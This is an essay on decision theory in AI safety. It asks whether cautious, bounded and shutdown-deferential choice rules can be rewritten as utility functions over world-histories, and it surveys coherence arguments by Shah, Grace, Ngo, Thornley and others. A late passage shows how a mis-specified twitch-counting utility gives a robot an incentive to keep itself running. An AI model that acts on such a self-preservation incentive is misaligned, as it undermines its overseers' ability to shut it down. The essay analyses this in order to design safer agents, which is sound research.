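# Rewriting Cautious, Bounded and Deferential Choice Rules as Preferences over World-Histories

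## Choice rules, utility functions and what it means to rewrite one as the other

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences affect its choices. Under the standard rule, an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Researchers in AI safety have proposed artificial agents that deliberately depart from this rule. Such an agent might give extra weight to bad possible outcomes, settle for a plan that is good enough, or let people switch it off even when it calculates that carrying on would be better.

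All these proposals change how the agent chooses. An alternative is to keep the standard rule and change what the agent wants, by giving it a utility function that favours cautious, moderate or obedient behaviour. Whether the two approaches are equivalent is partly a mathematical question, and answering it requires a few definitions.

### Histories, policies and lotteries

Suppose an agent must choose once between 5 units of some good for certain and a gamble that pays 11 units with probability 50% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 units on average, so an agent that maximizes the expected number of units gambles. A cautious agent takes the 5 units.

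A *history*, also called a "trajectory" or "world-history", is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. This decision has three possible histories: the agent accepts and holds 5, it gambles and holds 11, or it gambles and holds nothing. In a longer problem, a history may have thousands of steps, and two histories can end in the same state even if the agent acted very differently in each. A *utility function* over histories assigns a number to each history, so the number can depend on the agent's actions as well as the final state.

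A *policy* specifies, for every situation, what the agent does or the probability with which it takes each action. Here a policy is just the probability $x$ of gambling. The *environment* consists of the states, the available actions, the starting point and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Together, a policy and an environment determine a *lottery over histories*, which assigns a probability to every history. With the 50% gamble, the agent gets the safe 5 with probability $1-x$, 11 with probability $x/2$ and nothing with probability $x/2$.

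The expected utility of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $E$ is then

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, E)\, U(h),$$

where the sum runs over all histories $h$. If utility simply equals the number of units, this comes to $5(1-x) + 5.5x = 5 + 0.5x$, which is highest at $x = 1$. A *choice rule* (some papers call it a planner) is the procedure that turns a utility function and beliefs into a policy. Expected-utility maximization is one choice rule among many, and any other is a *departure*.

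### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and independence

The usual defence of the standard rule is a theorem, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, about when an agent's preferences between lotteries amount to maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists its four conditions as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that its preferences run in a consistent order. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. By the theorem, preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function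 is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

Continuity lets us measure utility. We set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 11 units at 1, then find the chance of getting 11 units that the agent considers exactly as good as 5 units for sure. For an agent that cares only about the average number of units, that chance is 5/11, or about 45%. If it is 60% for a more cautious agent, then 5 units have a utility of 0.6 for that agent. A 50% chance of 11 units has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent maximizes expected utility by declining the gamble and taking the 5 units. A single refusal therefore violates no axiom, and it takes a pattern of choices to show that an agent is following some other rule.

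The most important pattern is a violation of *independence*. Suppose an agent likes B at least as much as A. Independence requires the agent to like a gamble between B and a third outcome C at least as much as a gamble between A and C, if both gambles give C the same probability. The chance of C is common to both gambles, so it should not affect the comparison.

Dilute the running example by adding a 90% chance that the agent gets nothing whatever it picks. The choice is now between a 10% chance of 5 units and a 5% chance of 11. An agent that preferred the 5 before must prefer the 10% chance now, because the gap in expected utility between the two options has merely shrunk to a tenth of its former size:

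$$0.1\,\big[u(5) - 0.5\,u(11) - 0.5\,u(0)\big].$$

The bracket has the same sign in both choices. But a cautious agent might still switch, reasoning that it will probably end up with nothing anyway and might as well try for the larger prize.

Many people do choose in roughly this way. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which decides the prize (in dollars):

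| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, since it removes the risk of leaving with nothing, and also prefer L3 to L4, where that risk is large either way. No utility function over the prizes fits both preferences. The first requires $0.34\,u(2400)$ to exceed $0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500)$, and the second requires the reverse. The two lotteries in each pair have the same last column, so under independence that column should not affect the choice. Without it, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4.

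The theorem also covers agents that act over many steps if we take whole histories as the outcomes, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. A utility function over a finite set of histories can represent an agent's preferences between lotteries over those histories exactly when the preferences satisfy the four axioms.

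### The departures and what they are for

Designers propose a departure to obtain a *safety property*, a feature of behaviour that someone can check in both the original agent and its replacement.

Risk aversion is meant to keep the agent from taking reckless gambles, but the term is ambiguous. Economists usually model it by having each extra unit add less utility than the one before, as with the agent above that broke even at 60%. An agent like that still maximizes expected utility. Risk aversion departs from expected utility maximization when it changes how the agent treats probabilities, for instance by transforming them before using them to weight utilities.

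Bounded optimization is meant to keep the agent from choosing extreme plans that only a very thorough search for the maximum would find. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of options drawn from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might plausibly take in its place.

*Deference* is the disposition to follow instructions or accept shutdown without causing or preventing them. It is meant to produce an agent that does not resist correction. Not causing them matters as much as not preventing them, because an agent that provokes its own shutdown is also steering the people who are supposed to be in charge of it.

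### Three strengths of success

*Rewriting* takes an agent whose choice rule departs from expected-utility maximization, and replaces that rule and the agent's utility function with expected-utility maximization and a new utility function. How hard this is depends on how much of the old agent the new one has to reproduce.

The weakest requirement is that the new agent picks the same policy as the original in one environment. For the cautious agent in the running example, a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it accepts the 5 units and 0 to the other two is enough. Expected utility is then $1-x$, so the agent never gambles. This is a *trivial rewriting*, one whose utility function only rewards doing what the original policy does. Any deterministic policy can be rewritten this way.

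Agreement on the best policy does not settle how the other policies rank. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid containing a goal square and a fire square. Defining the task as "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish between walking straight into the fire and standing at the start for ever. Finding the best policy is often infeasible, so an artificial agent may well end up with a worse one. Subramani and colleagues give this as a reason for comparing the full ranking of policies.

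A stronger standard requires the new agent to rank all policies in the environment as the old one did. Suppose a designer cares only whether the agent keeps the safe 5 with a probability of at least 50%. Every policy with $x \le 0.5$ then ties for first place, and every other policy ties for last. If the three histories have utilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, expected utility is $(1-x)a + x(b+c)/2$. This is a straight line in $x$, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can make it flat up to $x = 0.5$ and then flat at a lower value. The trivial function from before still selects $x = 0$, which the designer accepts, so the rewriting meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one. Subramani and colleagues use a threshold objective like this one to show that functions from histories to numbers cannot express every ranking of policies.

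The strongest requirement is that the rankings agree in every environment. Suppose the chance of winning the gamble rises to 90%, making it worth 9.9 units on average, and the original cautious agent now takes it. The trivial function still ranks the safe 5 higher, because it assigns that history the highest utility whatever the odds. The function with utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 gives the gamble an expected utility of 0.9 and the safe option 0.6, so an agent maximising it takes the gamble at 90% and declines it at 50%, as the original agent does. Both functions passed the test in the first environment, so that test could not distinguish them.

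Under the definition that Subramani and colleagues use, one way of specifying objectives can express another if it can produce all the same rankings in every environment, even if the utility function differs from one environment to the next. This is a sensible way to compare formal languages, but it is too lenient for an agent that carries one utility function into situations its designers did not foresee. For such an agent, a single function must work in every environment, and the trivial function fails this requirement as soon as the odds change.

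The success of a rewrite also depends on what the new utility function can take into account. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the reward is usually *Markovian*, meaning that each step earns a number that depends only on the latest transition. The value of a history is the sum of these numbers, with later ones discounted. Abel and colleagues prove that no such reward can express certain sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of histories. In one of their examples, there are two states with two actions in each, and a designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If all three acceptable policies are optimal, the second action must be as good as the first in each state, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. A utility function over whole histories can make the forbidden policy worse than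 the others if the agent passes through both states, because it can give lower utility to exactly those histories in which the second action occurs in both.

Even a whole history of states and actions leaves out facts that a designer may care about. "Gambled and got nothing" is the same history whether the odds were 50% or 90%, so a utility function over histories must assign it the same utility in both cases. A designer who wants the agent to care how reckless the gamble was needs an *extended history*, which also records facts such as the odds, the options available or the rule used.

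### Who wants the rewriting, and why

People care about rewriting partly because of an argument about powerful AI. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and can end up where it began, with less money. Such arguments are meant to show that a capable agent will look like an expected-utility maximizer, and many people add that such maximizers are dangerous. Rohin Shah disputes the second step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He notes that a robot that only twitches also maximizes some utility function over histories, so calling an agent a utility maximizer doesn't show that it is dangerous, and researchers could try to build coherent systems that do not pursue goals in the worrying sense. But he thinks an agent that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function would probably be goal-driven most of the time,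 because a function that can be written down explicitly has to be fairly simple.

Other writers use rewriting to play down departures from expected utility maximization. The lecture-notes chapter *Risk* defends using a utility function that reflects everything the agent basically cares about, including whether its choices are risky or fair. A person who dislikes risk then still maximizes expected utility, and no new choice rule is needed each time someone points to another such concern. The chapter describes the disagreement with those who do change the rule as, to some extent, "just a difference in bookkeeping". Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* makes a related point about AI, that at least sometimes a formal model of how an advanced system decides may matter less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

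These arguments need the rewriting to succeed to different degrees. Shah's objection holds if a harmless agent maximizes some utility function, however contrived, so it only needs a function that matches the agent's policy in one environment. Someone who tells a designer that a cautious choice rule is really just a preference is making a much stronger promise, that the agent will still decline the bad gamble when it faces odds and options nobody considered when writing the utility function.

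## The claim that any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The cautious gambler's trivial rewriting was easy to find because every deterministic policy has a utility function of that kind. Some people conclude that proving an agent rational cannot prove it dangerous, and the mathematics supports this within limits. Others conclude that redescribing a cautious choice rule as a preference is empty, since any behaviour can be redescribed that way. The mathematics supports this only when the trivial function is the only one available.

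### A utility function for every policy

The best-known construction comes from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take a policy $\pi$ that picks exactly one action in every situation, and let $h$ stand for everything that has happened so far. Then define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

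The utility of a full history is the sum of these scores over all its steps.

To see that $\pi$ is optimal, suppose every history lasts $T$ steps. (If the agent breaks down, doing nothing becomes its only available action and still counts as a step.) No history can score more than $T$. An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 1 at every step, whatever happens by chance, so its expected utility is exactly $T$. Now suppose another policy has probability $p$ of departing from $\pi$ at some point. It scores 0 there, so its expected utility is at most $T - p$. So $\pi$ is optimal, and a policy ties with it only by acting identically in every situation it can reach. The proof doesn't depend on the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, so the same function works in every environment for which $\pi$ already specifies what to do.

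This construction applies even to a robot that only twitches. Its policy is to twitch regardless of what has happened before, so the utility function awards 1 for each twitch. Over 100 steps the robot scores 100, whereas one that twitches 60 times and then spends 40 steps crossing the room scores 60. The twitching robot is a perfect expected-utility maximizer, and there is no obvious way to exploit it. Shah adds that it could even be intelligent, in the sense of containing an accurate model of the world that doesn't affect what it does. He applies the same construction to an agent that always takes the action starting with the letter "A", and to one that follows a randomly generated list of actions.

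*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a similar result for reward functions. The result covers policies that randomize, but any other policy that chooses only among the same actions is then optimal too, so the reward does not favour any particular probabilities.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not exclude the twitching robot, because most of them concern choices between lotteries. In a deterministic world, as Shah notes, they require only a transitive order over outcomes, and an observer can always supply one by ranking the actual history highest. Even paying to travel in a circle is not evidence of inconsistency. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), imagines an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent ends up where it started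 and $150 poorer, but if its utility function covers whole histories, it may simply value the round trip.

### One policy, many splits

Shah keeps the choice rule fixed and varies the utility function, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let both vary. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally with some random noise. But people make systematic mistakes, so a machine that watches them has to infer both a reward function $R$ and a choice rule $p$ that turns $R$ into a policy. The pair is compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

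Compatibility turns out to be a very weak condition. For any policy and any reward function, there is a choice rule that leads from one to the other, namely the rule that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate pairs that are easy to build from any policy. For the cautious agent that takes 5 units and refuses the gamble, they look like this:

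| Choice rule | Reward for taking the 5 | Reward for gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and take the 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

The greedy pair is essentially Shah's construction. All three pairs produce the same behaviour, but one describes an agent that wants nothing, another an agent that always gets what it wants, and the third an agent that acts against its own goals at every step.

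If we don't know an agent's choice rule, the ambiguity about its reward can survive observation in any number of environments, because each of these pairs of choice rule and reward reproduces the complete policy. Watching the agent in enough different environments would remove the serious ambiguity if we knew that it maximized its reward. Whatever a machine does to try to help, there is some reward function compatible with the evidence for which its *regret*, the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved, is at least half the largest regret possible.

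Perhaps simplicity could pick out the sensible pair, in the way that scientists prefer a simple law to a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Take the simplest pair compatible with the policy. One short extra instruction, "apply the rule to the reward", yields the policy itself. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example "ignore the reward and output this policy". So

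$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{simplest compatible pair}) + c,$$

where $c$ is the small cost of the extra instructions. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Flipping signs is cheap as well. If $(p, R)$ fits the policy then so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. A sensible account of what a person wants and its exact opposite have almost the same length.

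These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0". Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this problem by considering only languages in which the basic operations are short. They also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to encode how far people fall short of their own goals in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some have changed their minds about the rational answer to Allais's problem after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*,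 meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that no amount of observation can supply these.

How much this matters for rewriting depends on how the agent was made. A designer who programs the agent's risk-weighting rule and utility function already knows both. But if an engineer trains an agent and then finds that it behaves cautiously, the engineer needs some assumption about the rule, or a way to look inside the agent, to tell whether the agent gives unusual weight to the chances of bad outcomes or maximizes the expectation of a utility function in which risk lowers utility.

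### What follows about danger

Shah disputes the inference that an agent is dangerous because it maximizes expected utility. The twitching robot satisfies the axioms but doesn't gather resources or resist interference, which people expect maximizers to do because both help with almost any goal.

A related worry is that a slightly wrong utility function leads a powerful maximizer to disaster. Shah replies that this also depends on the utility function. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. The worry is serious when the error concerns a high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, but a function that contains such concepts already describes an agent with goals.

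Shah is right as a point of logic, since a single counterexample defeats a claim about all rational agents. But his argument does not show that dangerous maximizers are unlikely. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and says that this is a fact about people, or about how people build agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives two more empirical reasons to expect maximizers: competition may favour agents that behave as if they had an objective, and reinforcement learning trains agents on an explicit numerical reward. Another common argument is that training will weed out agents that are open to sure losses. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) mentions that argument as a possible justification for modelling AI as a maximizer, but expresses scepticism about it.

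### What follows about emptiness

Every policy maximizes some utility function, but it doesn't follow that no utility function tells us anything about a policy. The claim that rewriting is empty requires that mistaken inference. Similarly, some polynomial passes through any fifty measurements, but finding that a straight line passes through all of them is still informative.

Like the straight line, the cautious gambler's utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 can be tested. They imply that the agent refuses the gamble whenever the chance of winning is below 60% and accepts it whenever the chance is higher. If the agent accepts at 55%, the function is wrong. A trivial function can't be tested this way if we may rebuild it after each observation, because we can make it fit acceptance at 55% as easily as refusal.

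The objection does succeed against the bare claim that a utility function exists. If someone insists that a deferential agent is "really" maximizing a utility function, but can only produce one built from the agent's policy, they have told the designer nothing new about the agent. They also still need to run the original choice rule to find out which actions have high utility.

### A pressure towards coherence

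Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour is compatible with maximizing something. She thinks compatibility is the wrong thing to ask about, because coherence requirements might make some behaviours much more likely than others without ruling any out.

Grace's argument depends on what goes on inside an agent. A creature called Alex might twitch in an elaborate sequence that its actual preferences do not favour. An outsider can invent a utility function for which the twitching is ideal, but it isn't Alex's. If Alex can notice and correct the problem, Alex will probably do so and then behave differently. Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The arguing couple will probably drive off once they agree.

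In a more realistic example, a software assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so it pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

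Grace guesses that a creature willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably become coherent by settling on a rate of about twelve, after which it will waste less and get more of what it wants. She thinks it is much less likely to develop a passion for one exact sequence of trades, and she expects few agents to become coherent by turning into something like the twitching robot.

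These hypotheses are plausible, but Grace presents them only as hypotheses. She points out that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem, so the pressure towards coherence cannot be overwhelming. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions under which this pressure would change an agent that nobody else is modifying. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the agent must see the loss as a reason to become coherent. Something with no preferences is not subject to this pressure. A designer of cautious agents can influence several of these conditions, which becomes important when an agent can modify itself.

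The discussion of Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong showed that she and Shah disagreed less than it seemed. Grace distinguished weak goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strong goals, which are pursued consistently and effectively. She was defending the step from weak goals to strong ones. Shah said that this step made sense, though he did not know how strong the effect was. He said he had been attacking the step from being intelligent to having any goals at all, and he thought it at best questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

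### Utility as a summary and utility as a mechanism

Ngo raised a different problem in the same discussion. A utility function can summarize what an agent does, or it can be something inside the agent that causes its actions. Shah's construction shows that everything has a utility function in the first sense. Grace needs the second sense, but she describes an inner preference as something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objects that this again defines preferences in terms of behaviour.

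Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage. But it would be unwise to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a points system that told doctors whom to treat first would be a great advance even without a precise definition of damage. Ngo agreed about triage but maintained that designing a liver requires knowledge of cells and tissues. He thinks that building an AI likewise requires knowledge of its concepts, instincts and desires.

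Rewriting a choice rule as a utility function changes the agent's mechanism even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a designer later adds a second good to what the agent values. An agent with a cautious choice rule will be cautious about the new good straight away, because the rule applies to whatever utilities it receives. An agent whose caution is part of its utility function will be cautious about the new good only if the designer adds caution to that part of the function too. If the designer doesn't, two agents that had identical policies before the change will now differ, and their earlier behaviour could not have revealed the difference.

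### Limiting what utility may depend on

Another response is to rule out the kind of utility function the construction relies on. Shah's function depends directly on the agent's actions. If utility could depend only on the state of the world, the construction would no longer account for the agent that paid $150 to return to San Francisco.

Ngo's essay raises several difficulties for this move. No theorem requires an agent to care about momentary states instead of whole histories. Many sensible goals are about histories, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether the author achieved that goal. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because it is slightly older and remembers the trip. To count both visits to San Francisco as the same outcome, we have to ignore details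 that people find unimportant, and the axioms don't require an AI to ignore the same ones. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used, though he stood by the broad argument.

John Wentworth and David Lorell apply such a restriction in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. In their setting, every action has a fully predictable result, the agent sees the whole state, and only the final state has value. They prove that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good.

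Suppose the twitching robot is in a house with three rooms, A, B and C, and can get from any room to any other in one step, while twitching leaves it where it is. Let $v$ be the value of ending up in a room. If the robot starts in A, it stays there even though it could end in B or C, so for staying to be optimal, $v(A)$ must be at least as high as $v(B)$ and $v(C)$. The same reasoning applies if it starts in B or C, so $v(A) = v(B) = v(C)$. Every policy is optimal when all rooms are equally good, so calling this one optimal doesn't distinguish it from any other.

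The general proof works backwards from the end. Let $V_T(s) = v(s)$, and for earlier times let

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where the maximum is over the states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. Suppose the policy moves to X from one state when Y was also available, and at the same time step moves to Y from a different state when X was also available. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal values at that time. It follows that the final state it reaches from X has the same value as the one it reaches from Y. When a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, only a constant $v$ will do. When the chains leave separate groups, we can rank the groups by which one the policy chooses over which, and this gives a $v$ that is not constant and makes the policy optimal.

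Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer the complaint that any system maximizes some utility function. In their view, coherence was always about utility over some specific thing, and it becomes a real constraint when an agent acts now to influence something far in the future. If we allow rewards at earlier steps, every policy becomes optimal again, because we can reward whatever it does at each step heavily enough to outweigh everything later.

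The theorem is a convincing answer within its setting, but the setting is narrow. It has no uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The theorem also requires several routes to the same final state. If an agent always starts in the same place and each path ends somewhere different, then each path is the best way to reach its own end. Finally, the argument about the three rooms depends on what the robot *would* do in B and C. Someone who has only seen the robot twitching in A can explain its behaviour by supposing that it likes A.

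Shah accepted this last point in a later exchange about his essay. He agreed that the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility is no longer vacuous if we know its counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that never arise. He still thought that coherence alone, with no assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely, did not imply any risk from AI. However, counterfactual behaviour constrains the utility function only if we also limit what the function may depend on. Shah's construction starts from a complete policy, which already includes counterfactual behaviour. For example, an agent might choose L2 over L1 and L3 over L4 in Allais's problem. No utility function over the prizes fits both choices, but a function that rewards the act of choosing L2 in the first case and L3 in the second does.

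Limits strict enough to exclude trivial utility functions can also exclude preferences that the designer of a safety proposal wants to express. For example, a designer may want an agent not to provoke its own shutdown. A utility function over final states can't capture this preference if the switched-off machine looks the same whether or not the agent provoked the shutdown.

### Whether coherence theorems exist

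Much of this debate assumes that theorems show an agent will suffer avoidable losses unless it maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but it contains nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can be made to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, which is about strategies that no alternative clearly beats, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

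Critics have replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow and that the theorems are obviously about coherence of some kind. *Math for AI safety* still called the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem in 2026. Thornley's more interesting claim, which does not depend on the name, is that an agent can violate completeness and still avoid every loss of this sort.

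Suppose somebody has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it doesn't, as may well happen, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent their preferences. This seems to expose them to a loss. They might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves them a dollar worse off. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. If they know in advance which trades are coming and their strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes them act against a preference.

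Thornley's agent cannot maximize expected utility, but on Shah's account every agent does, because Thornley is describing the agent's preferences, including the comparisons it leaves open, while Shah is describing its policy. If a person keeps the album, we can write a trivial utility function that rewards that choice. But the function ranks the album above the egg with the dollar, and the person does not. Rewriting such an agent this way therefore preserves its actions but loses the fact that it has no preference between the two options.

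The example also gives less reason to expect that avoiding waste leads to expected-utility maximization, since its agent avoids waste by remembering what it has turned down. This defence does not cover every departure from expected-utility maximization. A risk-weighting agent can compare any two lotteries, so its preferences have no gaps. It violates the independence axiom instead, and defending it requires a separate reply to arguments that this violation leaves the agent worse off.

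### Three tests for a rewriting with content

A useful rewriting must do more than the trivial one. The debate suggests three tests a designer could apply to a proposed utility function.

**The function's definition does not mention the policy.** It should refer to things like how many units the agent holds or whether the agent has disabled a switch, so that we can calculate it without looking up or running the old choice rule. Shah's function fails because $\pi$ appears in its definition. A short definition can also fail, since "score 1 for doing what the old rule recommends" only repeats the rule. We should expect such cases from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because adding a short instruction to any policy is enough to produce a degenerate pair.

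**The function ranks the options that the agent did not choose.** If the cautious gambler is also offered a 50% chance of 8 units, the gambler's utilities rank that option last. Taking the 5 units has a utility of 0.6, and the gamble for 11 has an expected utility of 0.5. The utility of 8 units is between 0.6 and 1, so a 50% chance of them has an expected utility below 0.5. The trivial function assigns 1 to taking the 5 units and 0 to both gambles, so it doesn't favour either gamble if the safe option disappears. Shah's step-by-step function ranks the alternatives only by counting deviations, so a hundred-step plan with one deviation scores 99 however serious the deviation is.

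A claim to reproduce the original ranking is informative because it can be false. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example of an environment with four policies, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, or 12 after accounting for symmetry. A reward function can make any of the four policies the best one, but reward functions can represent only six of the 12 rankings.

A utility function is a useful description of an agent when it predicts what the agent does in a new environment. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that everything maximizes a constant utility function, and that this description makes no false predictions because it makes no real ones. They call something a non-trivial agent only if it responds rationally to a utility function and behaves differently in at least two contexts. The gambler that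 refuses at 50% and accepts at 90% meets the second condition, while a robot that twitches in every context does not. The second condition is not sufficient by itself, since a policy can vary between contexts and still be optimal for a utility function defined in terms of that policy.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. The score measures how much better we can predict the mouse's movements by assuming it cares only about getting the cheese than by guessing at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options. One that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at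 random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because reliably minimizing a utility function is as predictable as maximizing it. So the anti-greedy agent would again count as goal-directed, and a high score doesn't show whether an agent is maximizing the utility function or minimizing it.

Predictions from past behaviour have limits even if the agent is a genuine maximizer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives conditions under which an observer can rule out at least one of an agent's possible decisions after its environment changes. If the agent maximizes only approximately, ruling out a decision requires data showing that another is better by more than a fixed margin, so agents that are less sensitive to small differences in utility are harder to predict.

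A utility function with content can also be wrong, which matters for safety. Suppose an engineer describes the twitching robot as an agent that gets one unit of utility per twitch. The description is short, ranks every history and fits the robot's behaviour so far. Now suppose the robot has a battery that lasts 10 steps, and a charger that takes one step to use and provides power for another 10. Over 20 steps, the original robot twitches 10 times and stops. A maximizer of twitches would twitch nine times, recharge, and twitch 10 more times, 19 in total. Shah's function still selects the original behaviour, because standing idle is all the robot can do with a flat battery, and this counts as following its policy. An engineer who installs the twitch-counting function to reproduce the harmless robot would instead get a machine with an incentive to keep itself running.

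## Risk aversion as a curved utility function and as a rule for weighing chances

The cautious gambler's utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 fit its choices between 5 units and a gamble for 11, but they don't explain its caution. Its utility function may flatten out as units accumulate, in which case it already maximizes expected utility and there is nothing to rewrite. Or it may value all units equally but give a good result less weight than its probability warrants.

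Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use this same choice between a reliable 5 and a 50% chance of 11 to illustrate why a designer might want a cautious agent. Such an agent prefers a modest, reliable result to a gamble with a better average but a substantial risk of failure. Both models have this safety property in the running example, but they lose it in different cases.

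### Curving the utility function

Let $x$ be the number of units the agent ends up with, and let

$$u(x) = -e^{-x/10}.$$

This function always rises, but ever more slowly. Zero units have a utility of −1, 5 units have −0.607 and 11 units have −0.333. The gamble's expected utility is halfway between −1 and −0.333, at −0.666, which is lower than −0.607, so the agent takes the 5 units. The gamble is worth the same to the agent as a sure $-10\ln(0.666)$, or about 4.06, units. If we rescale the function so that zero units score 0 and 11 units score 1, then 5 units score 0.59. This agent is therefore almost the same as the gambler who breaks even at a 60% chance of winning.

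Economists call such a function *concave*. They use several, including the logarithm, but with the exponential, an agent's caution doesn't depend on its wealth. Giving the agent another $w$ units beforehand multiplies all its utilities by the same positive number, $e^{-w/10}$, which doesn't change how it ranks any gambles.

A curved utility function seems to be the wrong explanation for some cautious choices. In an example from *Buchak on risk and rationality*, someone prefers £50 for certain to a coin toss for £100. Expected utility theory can explain this if the second £50 is worth less to them than the first, yet the preference seems just as reasonable in someone who values every pound equally. Conversely, *Risk* points out that money could have declining value for a person who loves the thrill of risky options.

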